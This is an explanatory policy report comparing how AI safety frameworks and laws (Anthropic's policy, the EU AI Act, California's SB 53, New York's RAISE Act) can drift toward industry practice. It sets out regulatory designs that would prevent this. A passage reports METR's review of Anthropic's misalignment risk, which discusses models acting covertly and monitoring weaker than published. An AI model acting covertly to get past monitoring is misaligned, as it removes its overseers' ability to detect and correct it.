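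Anthropic's policy makes it harder to excuse a decision by pointing to competitors. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy can normally approve a risk report themselves. A report that relies on a major marginal risk argument needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and must explain the benefits of going ahead and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. But the board and the trust will rely largely on the company's own account of its competitors.

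### Has anyone used a competitor clause?

No company seems to have announced that it lowered a safeguard under one of these clauses. Williams and colleagues discuss their use only as a possibility, and Anthropic kept its existing protections when it rewrote its policy. The lack of announcements is stronger evidence that OpenAI has not lowered a safeguard than that Google DeepMind has not, because OpenAI promised to make any such change public. Google DeepMind's security clause, as Williams and colleagues quote it, includes no such promise. A company could also respond to rivals with weaker safeguards by never introducing one it would otherwise have built, which outsiders would be unlikely to notice.

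Anthropic and Google DeepMind both changed their commitments deliberately, so neither case is drift in the strict sense, where a rule loosens without anyone amending it. Anthropic loosened its rule through a dated amendment with published reasons. The main reason it gave was competition, so its policy still followed the industry. Google DeepMind narrowed its clause in September 2025.

OpenAI tightened its rules in 2026 after trouble with its own models, without waiting for competitors to do the same. A research model gained limited internet access, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. Its November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, describes its current controls. Frontier training has no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI has also introduced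 safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough, and it reviews a model before moving it from research to staff use and again before release.

Anthropic's third scenario is meant to spread improvements like these. If OpenAI's halt system is significantly better than Anthropic's and no more expensive to build, Anthropic has promised to make a significant effort to match it. Williams and Freund consider this promise a valuable addition that other companies should copy. The promise is less demanding than the old pause commitment because Anthropic can keep releasing models while it tries. It also works only if rivals publish enough about their safeguards for Anthropic to recognise a better one.

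Companies can also copy each other's safety practices without any clause that refers to competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had made them choose Anthropic, and writes that those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. He has an obvious interest in this account, but there is some evidence that safety frameworks spread this way, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first.

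### Outside reviews and the November threshold

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. Its reasons included that the models were unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, and that monitoring would probably limit the harm if they tried.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed that argument in October. Its best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence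 suggested.

This shows how hard it is to compare competitors' safeguards. A rival relying on Anthropic's public report would have overrated Anthropic's monitoring, so a promise to match or stay ahead of it would have been based on a mistake. That mistake would have led the rival to aim too high, but other errors could lead a company to aim too low. If the risk was low mainly because the models were limited, it will rise as they improve unless the safeguards improve too.

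Two more reviews, both by METR, followed on November 5. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's threshold for accelerating AI research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. Competition therefore leads companies to withhold some of the information that others would need to apply a competitor clause.

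This threshold requires the rate of progress to double, which is a large jump. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Automation must also be a plausible main cause, and the trend must seem likely to speed up further. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised an independent analysis released the same day as finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. That comparison differs slightly from the threshold's, because Anthropic was already using AI in its research a year earlier.

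On November 10, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, Anthropic told American regulators that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, according to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. A day earlier it had published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, although it called that judgement uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts acceleration that Anthropic expects as well as what it has observed.

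Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports, citing the *Financial Times*, that Anthropic had activated part of its safety policy shortly before its share sale. At this threshold, the policy commits the company to ambitious security research, centralised logs of all critical AI development, which AI systems search for suspicious behaviour, regular tests of its models' alignment, and stronger attempts to break its own safeguards. Anthropic had already started the security projects by April, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that on October 6, almost three months early, it completed its goal for attacking its own safeguards. An outside organisation must now also review any risk report that covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions.

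The determination probably also makes the first two competitor scenarios relevant for the first time, since both depend on Anthropic having or expecting a highly capable model. Whether either obliges Anthropic to delay depends on what it can establish about its competitors.

On November 30, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Amodei still opposes a general pause in AI development, which he considers infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might get ahead. Anthropic's pause covers only general release, whereas its old policy implied a halt to training and deployment. It is still a costly step, and the company took it without waiting for its competitors, nine months after removing its commitment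 to pause.

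## Statutes and codes that take their content from industry practice, 2024 to 2026

Anthropic could drop its promise to pause because the promise was self-imposed. Since January 1, 2026, however, California has required the largest AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and the European Union uses similar frameworks to check whether developers comply with its AI Act. Practices that companies adopted voluntarily from 2023 on have become legal duties. Both laws also refer to industry-wide practice, so companies can still change some of these duties by changing what they do.

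### The most advanced models

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, apply to models with *systemic risk*. A risk is systemic if it could do widespread damage and is specific to "high-impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of "the most advanced general-purpose AI models".

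This anchor moves whenever a developer releases a better model. Going by the index scores quoted earlier, a strictly literal reading would cover Claude Fable 5.2 (368 points) but not Kimi K3.1 Pro (337). If Kimi K3.1 Pro had come out in August 2026 instead of November, it would have been among the most advanced models in the world. A danger can drop out of the definition in the same way. Once ordinary models can also help a novice build a weapon, that help is no longer specific to the most advanced models, even though more people can get it.

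The Act also sets a fixed threshold. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a number that developers pass more easily every year. Meta used almost four times as many to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code for these models warned that there could be hundreds of them within a few years. In their statement, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they said they had written the code for only 5 to 15 companies and urged the European Commission to update the threshold or consider capabilities directly. As AI spreads, the presumption covers a growing share of models, while the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities covers a shrinking share.

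### High-risk systems and late standards

The Act also requires developers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to make them accurate, robust and open to human oversight, taking into account the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The Act does not define this phrase, which also appears in EU law on medical devices. In ISO 14971, the main risk management standard for those devices, state of the art means accepted good practice, which need not be the most advanced solution. If courts read the AI Act the same way, the duty will become stricter only after most of the field has accepted a better method.

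*Harmonised standards*, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request, are supposed to supply the detail. Before a standard gains legal effect, the Commission reviews whether it accurately reflects the law, according to its *General FAQ*. A company that follows the standard is then presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. A published standard therefore replaces a changing reference point with a dated text that stays the same until someone revises it.

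Most of the standards requested for the EU AI Act don't exist yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to deliver them by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that the first standard, which covers a company's internal quality procedures, took effect on October 14, 2026, almost three and a half years after the request. Partly because of the delay, EU lawmakers postponed the rules for uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as toys from August 2027 to August 2028.

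To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to skip the final vote on a standard if an earlier consultation went well. In that case they will address reviewers' comments in the next version, according to *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), which calls the measure exceptional and temporary. Companies may therefore spend some years following a first edition whose faults reviewers have already pointed out. A group has also pressed the Commission about the drafting committee's transparency and range of experts, according to a complaint file at the European Ombudsman.

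A 2026 amendment to the Act sets a standard that developers cannot meet just by matching industry practice. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that foreseeably produce sexual images of real people without their consent, unless the developer has reasonable and adequate safeguards. Under the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), safeguards are adequate if they match state-of-the-art measures and also demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely.

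### The Code of Practice

The Commission has not yet requested standards for general-purpose models. Developers can instead sign a code of practice, which independent experts drafted with comments from companies and civil society. The Commission published it in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, and Meta refused. Signing gives a company an agreed way to show that it complies, but not the legal presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would bring. The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules since August 2026.

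The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires each signatory to adopt a "state-of-the-art" safety framework, keep it up to date and reassess it at least every 12 months. Companies still decide which risks are acceptable, but they must set measurable levels of risk, include at least one that the model has not reached, and justify their choices to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises them. Every signatory must also assess four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Because this list is fixed, it is harder for a company to argue that a danger no longer counts because it has become common.

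The code defines state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Of the three readings that lawyers use, this is closest to the most advanced knowledge, and it is much stricter than the likely reading for hiring software. The definition should also raise the standard over time, because once every developer has adopted a new testing method, that method is best practice and the state of the art has to be something better. Signatories may use a less advanced method only if it can conclusively rule out systemic risk.

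Two exceptions compare a model with others. The first covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the code came out or have passed the company's full risk assessment, with a report to the AI Office. The new model must score no higher on relevant tests, apart from minor increases that add no material risk, and must have no differences that make it materially more dangerous. For a qualifying model, the company can skip independent outside testing and need not give outside researchers free access after release.

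Minor increases can add up. If a company treats two points on a 100-point test as immaterial, and each model serves as the reference for the next, a score of 50 can become 70 after ten releases. The code slows this down by requiring a full internal assessment each time and a safety margin for measurement errors. But its criteria seem to allow a model that skipped outside testing to become the next reference, so a company could release models this way for years without outside testing. The company also needs detailed knowledge of the reference model, which in practice mostly limits it to its own models, so competitors' releases affect this exception much less than they affect a post-AI baseline.

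They matter more for the second exception, under which a signatory need not protect a model against theft at all if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. America's AI Diffusion Rule had a similar clause but compared training operations. Comparing capabilities is better in principle, but the company makes the comparison itself, and the code does not specify which capabilities count. A closed model could therefore qualify, as under the American rule, even if it were better at cyberattacks than any open one. The code tells signatories to interpret all of it in light of reducing systemic risk, which would let the AI Office insist on a separate comparison for each danger. The exception covers only security against theft, so the company must still keep its safeguards against misuse.

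### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 on September 29, 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state law specifically about the safety and transparency of frontier AI. Its main duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. The bill's text, in AGORA's database entry *California SB 53 September 2025*, states that major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently. The legislature therefore made the practice compulsory.

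Each of these companies must write, publish and follow a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. The first is how it incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". On this subject, the law requires a company only to describe its approach, so a company could probably comply by explaining that it adopts few of those practices. Once the framework is public, breaking it can cost up to $1 million per violation. A company may change its framework at any time, including to loosen it, if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

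SB 53 also contains a pre-AI baseline. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information from a model if the public can already get it in "a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model). A company therefore cannot call a danger negligible on the grounds that a rival's chatbot or a free open model gives the same answer. Anthropic's first policy excluded other companies' language models from its baseline for the same reason.

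The baseline has no date, so it can change over time. If someone posts a chatbot's answer on a public forum, a company could argue that the forum is a source other than a foundation model. As more AI-written text appears online, the exclusion could gradually cover more model output. But it applies only to information. A textbook chapter on growing viruses does not explain why a particular experiment failed, so a model that diagnoses the failure step by step gives help that no public page offers in similar form.

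Lawmakers added this exclusion in amendments that also made it harder to update the law and check compliance. According to a California Legislature analysis, the amendments removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers. Instead, from January 1, 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether the legislature should update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The department must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can verify this.

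The review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk, so nobody has to check each year whether the public-information exclusion has widened. Its recommendations also change nothing until legislators act. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues on these grounds that the law "lacks updateability". The legislature did anticipate one effect of capability diffusion, stating that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that new legislation may then be necessary.

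### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. As Americans for Responsible Innovation described it that November, the bill required reasonable safeguards and barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. A court applying that rule could have found a company at fault even if it had fully followed its own framework, much as Learned Hand found a tugboat company at fault even though it had followed common industry practice.

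New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it to resemble California's law. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and drops the original ban on unreasonably risky releases. It is stricter than California's law in some respects, since it requires companies to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours rather than 15 days and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Illinois has adopted a similar law. Large developers will soon face much the same duty in all three states, but each company's own framework will determine much of what that duty involves.

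### Defences for following NIST

Some states have instead tied liability to a government document. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework mostly describes steps for finding and managing risks, and sets no maximum level of risk. Under a Texas law in force since January 1, 2026, a company that finds its own violation through internal review can avoid liability if it substantially complies with the most recent version of NIST's guide to generative AI or another recognised framework.

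The words "most recent version" mean that the standard changes whenever NIST publishes an update, on a date anyone can look up. A federal decision can therefore change a Texas defence without a vote in Texas. In July 2025 the White House called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its framework. If NIST also removed the advice on misinformation from its generative AI guide, a company could do less about misinformation and still keep the Texas defence.

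Colorado's 2024 law on AI discrimination offered a similar defence. Legislators postponed the law from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May with a narrower one before it took effect. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies a defence against certain data breach claims if their security programmes follow recognised frameworks, including one from NIST. When a framework changes, companies have one year to comply with the new version. During that year they can keep the defence even if their security practices no longer address current threats.

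### What twelve company frameworks contain

How much these laws require depends on what companies have put in their frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

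They also calculated the score of a hypothetical company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion. It would get 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, at 75% against 20%, and narrowest in analysing and evaluating risk, at 39% against 17%. Governance covers matters such as who makes decisions and who checks them. Companies could probably improve fastest there, because they can copy methods from other industries, while methods for measuring AI risk are still being developed.

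These figures give a rough idea of how much depends on a law's wording.

| What the law refers to | Which practices that includes | Nearest score |
|---|---|---|
| Industry-consensus best practices, as in SB 53 | Those that most companies share | About 18% |
| Best practice | The best that any company has adopted on each point | 54% |
| State of the art, as in the EU code | Something beyond best practice | Above 54% |

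The first score may be too high, because two companies that each score 18% could have met different criteria and have little in common. SB 53 also refers to national and international standards, which may require more than the companies' common practice.

Most companies scored near zero on looking for unknown risks, and none reached 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. The frameworks often describe important steps, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". Commitments worded that way are hard to breach, so California's penalty gives companies a reason to write vaguely. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

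They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification. SB 53 now requires a justification for every material change, and the EU code requires signatories to keep a log of changes, so weakened commitments should become easier to spot.

The study measured what companies wrote, so a company with a poor document and careful engineers would score badly. The criteria came from a risk management framework that one of the researchers helped write, and scoring involved judgement. The results describe frameworks from 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy. Even so, different reasonable criteria would probably not close a gap as large as the one between 18% and 54%, since other companies in the industry had already adopted the better practices.

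### Should companies write their own standard?

The main argument for basing laws on company practice is that companies know the most. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts prepared for the governor, proposed a "trust but verify" approach. In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify*, a report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues on how to put SB 53 into practice. They warn that lawmakers who act early may entrench bad rules, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by letting companies design their safeguards and making them disclose evidence that can inform later laws.

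Speed is another advantage of this approach. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first, while Europe's standards bodies needed more than three years to produce one standard on quality procedures. A detailed statute from 2023 would probably have included little about AI that speeds up AI research, which is now one of the main concerns. But the same flexibility lets companies weaken their commitments as well as strengthen them. In February 2026, Anthropic added public risk reports but removed its commitment to pause.

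The case for trust depends on verification, and lawmakers have so far enacted less of it. California removed the audit requirement, and New York's amended law dropped the ban that would have let a court judge the risk itself. California's law still protects whistleblowers and requires public reports, incident reports and summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally, which go to the state's emergency services office. Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a first step and conclude that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI. People who can do this work are scarce, and companies hire many of them. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its authors has joined Anthropic, one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, and another author has moved to the California office that receives the reports.

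Laws can also change the practice they borrow from. In November 2025 METR (2025) released an example framework to help companies meet the EU code and SB 53. METR wrote that it did not believe the document was state of the art or reduced risks to acceptable levels. Companies can copy it freely, and those new to these laws have good reason to start from it. If enough of them do, its contents could become an industry consensus, even though METR never recommended them as good practice, and other companies would then have to say how they follow it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the EU code, as a minimum standard, may shape what people expect of developers worldwide.

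In negligence cases, most American states treat obeying a safety statute or following industry custom as evidence of reasonable care, but not as proof of it. A developer sued over a disaster could show a jury that it followed its published framework, as SB 53 requires, and that its rivals' frameworks were similar. If the developer had helped to create both the custom and the content of the legal duty, these two pieces of evidence would largely repeat each other. The plaintiff's best reply would be to point to safety practices that a competitor had adopted and the defendant had not.

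## Designs that keep a standard from drifting

Regulators of cars, factories, reactors and railways have also had to write standards for industries that knew more than they did. They have tried at least eight ways to keep those standards from drifting, and AI proposals now before lawmakers reuse several of them.

A hypothetical industry of ten chatbot firms makes the designs easier to compare. In year one, each firm blocks 95% of the dangerous requests it receives, such as requests for help with a weapon. By year three, the firms block 99%, 98%, 96%, 94%, 92%, 88%, 85%, 80%, 70% and 60%, so the median is 90%. A rule that each firm must match the typical firm required 95% in year one and requires 90% in year three. The rule has not changed, but a firm may now let through twice the share of dangerous requests.

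### A baseline fixed at a date

Lawmakers can choose a year and measure everyone against that year's level, as Anthropic and OpenAI do for some of their thresholds. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, froze rich countries' use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals at the 1986 level and scheduled cuts from there. Because 1986 was already over, no country could increase its allowance by using more. Countries have since phased out nearly 99% of the substances the treaty controls.

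A baseline set in the future can be inflated before it takes effect. In 2007 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to measure developing countries' use of some replacement chemicals against the average for 2009 and 2010, which gave those countries a reason to use more in the meantime. A past baseline can also be too high to require any cuts. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 allowed Russia to emit as much greenhouse gas as it had in 1990, but Soviet industry had collapsed since then, and Russian emissions were already far below that level.

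In the ten-firm industry, a year-one baseline still requires 95% in year three, so three firms pass and seven fail. It is harder to decide which test the 95% should apply to. If inspectors keep using the year-one questions, firms learn them while attackers find new wording. If inspectors write a harder test, a firm that blocked 95% of the old questions may block only 80% of the new ones with the same filter. Inspectors can run both tests on one filter in the same year and use the results to convert the old pass mark, here to 80%. A dated baseline becomes outdated mainly when nobody updates the test and converts the pass mark.

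### Absolute limits on risk

A limit on the risk itself does not depend on what competitors do. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the goal that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people living nearby already face, and it set a similar goal for cancer.

That goal is tied to the rate of accidental deaths, which rose from about 40 per 100,000 Americans in 1986 to nearly 70 in 2022, largely because of drug overdoses. Read literally, the goal now allows a reactor to be about 70% more dangerous than it allowed in 1986. In practice, officials use fixed figures derived from the goal, such as no more than one badly damaged reactor core in 10,000 years of operation, and the rise in overdose deaths has not changed them.

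Aviation regulators also based a standard on existing risk, but they kept it fixed as flying became much safer. Large aircraft once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. The regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible faults that could destroy it, so they allowed each fault to occur once per billion hours. Arnold Barnett of MIT calculated that a passenger's chance of dying on a commercial flight fell from about 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to about 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The limit was only one cause of this improvement, along with better training, accident investigation and navigation.

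Nobody can check such small numbers directly. By the time of the Fukushima accident in 2011, the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,500 years, and five had melted down in major accidents. That rate, one meltdown per 2,900 years of operation, is more than three times the American benchmark, although most of those reactors did not have to meet it. A company can also avoid the strictest limit by underrating a danger. Boeing judged that a malfunction of the 737 MAX's automatic nose-down system would be less than catastrophic, so the one-in-a-billion limit did not apply. The system contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. Officials can also change a number, as they did when they repeatedly raised the limit on computer exports.

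Suppose a law lets each of ten chatbot firms answer at most 50 dangerous requests a year. If each firm receives 1,000 in year one, it has to block 95% of them. If use has quadrupled by year three, each has to block 98.75%, and only the best firm does. A fixed 95% requirement would have let the number of answered requests quadruple.

### The best performers as the measure

For twenty years, the US Clean Air Act told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set limits on toxic air pollutants that protected health with "an ample margin of safety". The agency could rarely establish what level was safe, and by 1990 it had regulated only seven pollutants. Congress then told it to base limits on what the cleanest plants already achieved, which was easier to determine.

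Since 1990, the limit for an industry's existing plants cannot be weaker than the average of the best-performing 12%. If the industry has fewer than 30 plants, the EPA uses the best five. A new plant must match the best-controlled similar plant. The EPA may set stricter limits after considering cost, but it cannot use cost to justify limits weaker than these minimums. By the mid-2000s it had issued standards for about 170 kinds of industrial source.

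Twelve percent of ten firms is barely more than one, so a literal 12% rule would set the floor for the chatbot industry at about 99%. Basing the floor on the best five firms puts it at 95.8%, and it would stay there even if the other five switched their filters off entirely. The design also gives leading firms a commercial reason to improve, since each improvement may raise their rivals' costs.

A standard based on what the best performers achieve gives no protection against drift if they all get worse together. It also works badly if the best performers had an easier job. A chatbot sold only to schools, for example, attracts few determined attackers. People also have reason to dispute who counts as best. In 2007 a federal court struck down the EPA's limits for brick kilns because the agency had not properly based them on what the best kilns achieved.

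The floor reflects industry practice at the time the standard was set. The EPA must review each standard at least every eight years, but a court ruled in 2013 that it doesn't have to recalculate the floor each time. The standard therefore doesn't loosen when the industry gets worse, and it tightens only if officials decide to tighten it.

### Deadlines for technology that does not exist yet

A technology-forcing rule sets a level that nobody has reached and a date for reaching it. In the Clean Air Act of 1970, Congress required new cars to emit about 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by 1975. Manufacturers said they could not do it, but lawmakers had reason to doubt them. In 1969 the government had accused the carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, in a case that ended in a settlement. Setting the level in a statute prevents companies from keeping the standard low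 by agreeing not to improve, which they could do indefinitely if the standard were based on industry custom.

Most 1975 models had catalytic converters, so the rule brought a new device to market quickly. But the deadlines slipped, and cars met the original limits on hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide only around 1980 and 1981. Congress weakened the limit on nitrogen oxides, and the original limit returned with the 1994 models.

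California had less success with its 1990 rule that 2% of the cars large manufacturers sold in 1998 must produce no emissions. Batteries were not good enough, and the state dropped the 1998 requirement in 1996. If a law told the ten chatbot firms to block 99.5% by year three, all ten would miss the target. The regulator would then have to shut down the whole industry or postpone the deadline, and firms that expect a postponement have less reason to try.

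### At least as safe as the system it replaces

GAMAB, the European rail principle mentioned earlier, stands for French words meaning "globally at least as good". The comparison covers the whole system, so engineers can accept a driverless metro that is worse in one respect if it is better in others. They can often show that a new system is no worse than the old one without knowing how often either will fail, which is a great advantage over absolute limits. Equilibrium adjustment in search law has a similar aim, but judges have to guess what the old balance was.

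A 2013 EU regulation on railway risk assessment lets engineers judge a design's safety by comparing it with an existing system only if that system has proved acceptably safe in use and would still be approved today. Without these conditions, a company could justify a poor design by comparing it with a worse one still in service.

If each chatbot firm had to match its own previous model, none of the ten could have fallen below 95%, and the best would have had to stay at 99%. A newcomer has no previous model, so it would use the firm that blocks 60% as its benchmark, unless the law copied the EU's condition. Depending on the scoring, an overall comparison could also let a firm make up for a weaker biological weapons filter by blocking more insults.

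### Commitments that can only tighten

Under American energy law, the government may tighten the efficiency standards for household appliances but may not loosen them. In January 2001, the Clinton administration required new central air conditioners to be 30% more efficient. The Bush administration tried to lower this to 20%. In 2004 a federal appeals court ruled that it could not, because the stricter standard had already been published, and the 30% requirement took effect in 2006.

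The rule stopped a government from weakening a standard, but it would also have stopped the government from loosening a standard that was too strict by mistake. Officials who know they can never loosen a standard may also set a weak one to begin with. The Clean Water Act handles this better by generally forbidding weaker limits when a factory renews its permit, but allowing them in listed circumstances, including new information and technical mistakes in the old permit.

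A one-way commitment should usually apply to a common floor, as the ten firms show. If each firm had to keep to its own best result, the firm at 99% would break the rule by slipping to 98%, while a firm that had never done better than 95% would comply by staying there. Every firm would learn not to exceed the minimum. With a common floor of 95% that can only rise, the leading firms can experiment above it without breaking the rule.

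### Strict liability

A company that uses explosives generally has to pay for the damage to its neighbours, however careful it was. Courts do not need to consider what other blasting companies do, so no company's liability falls if the industry becomes less careful.

American courts impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, a category that depends partly on current practice. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* requires that the activity be highly dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care, and that it not be "one of common usage". Driving fails the second condition because almost everybody does it. A court might accept that training the most advanced AI models is unusual today but decide otherwise once many companies do it. Legislators can prevent this by naming the activity in a statute, as Congress did for oil spills in 1990 after the *Exxon Valdez* disaster.

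Strict liability makes each of the ten firms pay for damage its failures contribute to, without setting a blocking rate. Suppose each firm receives 4,000 dangerous requests in year three, and each answered request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to $100 million of damage, an expected cost of $10,000. A firm that blocks 90% expects to pay $4 million a year. Reaching 99% would save it $3.6 million a year, whatever its competitors do, so it should improve its filter if that costs less.

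The incentive shrinks if the firm cannot pay for all the damage. If the odds were one in a million and the damage $10 billion, the expected cost per request would be the same. But a firm worth $500 million could lose only a twentieth of that, so reaching 99% would save it only $180,000. Victims must also prove that a particular chatbot helped cause the harm, which may be impossible if the attack's planners used several. Compulsory insurance would help cover the damage but would not make causation easier to prove.

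### Scheduled review by a public body

A fixed standard can stay useful if somebody has to reconsider it regularly, but a deadline for doing so works only if somebody, usually a court, can enforce it. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to review its national limits on common pollutants every five years with the help of independent scientists. The EPA set its limit on lead in the air in 1978 and did not change it until 2008, by which time research had shown that much smaller amounts harm children. The review made the limit ten times stricter, but about 25 years late.

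The Montreal Protocol has a stronger safeguard against drift. Expert panels report at least every four years, and members can then vote to speed up the cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals. The vote binds all members without each parliament having to ratify the change.

China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has updated its guidance on AI every year since 2024. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the third edition, revises the committee's classification of risks in response to developments such as AI agents and automated cyberattacks, and an appendix sets out principles for grading risks. Annual editions suit a field that changes this fast, but the framework is only guidance, so companies aren't legally required to follow it. California's yearly review is narrower but required by law.

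### What each design demands in year three

The table applies each design to the ten firms as they are in year three, although firms under a binding rule would probably have behaved differently. It uses the assumptions above, including the fourfold growth in requests.

| Design | Share of dangerous requests a firm must block | Firms that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Typical practice (no protection against drift) | 90% | 5 |
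| Baseline fixed at year one | 95% | 3 |
| At most 50 answered requests a year | 98.75% | 1 |
| Average of the best five | 95.8% | 3 |
| Technology-forcing target | 99.5% | 0 |
| At least as safe as the firm's previous model | The firm's own last level, so never below 95% | 3, if they improved steadily |
| Common floor that can only rise | At least 95% | 3 at most |
| Strict liability | No set share | All may operate, and all pay for harm |
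| Scheduled review | 95% until reviewers change it | 3 |

Several designs give the same result here because they all start from the year-one level, but they diverge when firms' performance changes. If all ten firms fell to 50% in year four, the best-five measure would also fall to 50% if officials recalculated it, while the fixed baseline would stay at 95%. If one firm found a cheap way to block 99.9%, the fixed baseline would still be 95%. Under the other designs, the discovery would have an effect only if officials acted or costs gave the firms a reason to adopt it.

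### AI proposals in 2026

Congress has passed none of the American proposals. In November, Senate Democrats were still debating how to set up guardrails in the next Congress, according to the Associated Press article *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026).

The most detailed bill is the FRONTIER Act. It combines several designs, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It defines a catastrophe using fixed thresholds of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of property damage in one incident. Large developers would publish safety frameworks that draw on widely accepted industry practice, as in California. But a new under secretary of commerce would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for those frameworks, so the industry could not lower its standards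 below them.

Other parts of the bill could drift. It counts a model's help with weapons only if the help is "not otherwise publicly available". Unless the final text or the rules specify that help from other AI models doesn't count as publicly available, as California's law does, a dangerous open-weight release could narrow the definition for everyone. Licensed outside organisations would judge whether the largest developers reduce risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as one where a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, an expected loss of $10 billion, would fail this test if its expected benefits were worth $5 billion but pass if they were worth $50 billion. The test therefore allows more danger as AI becomes more useful.

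The bill would also let the under secretary loosen the law by raising the thresholds of computing power, revenue and spending that decide which developers it covers, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. If training becomes more efficient, smaller developers could build dangerous models below the thresholds, and Congress would have to act to cover them.

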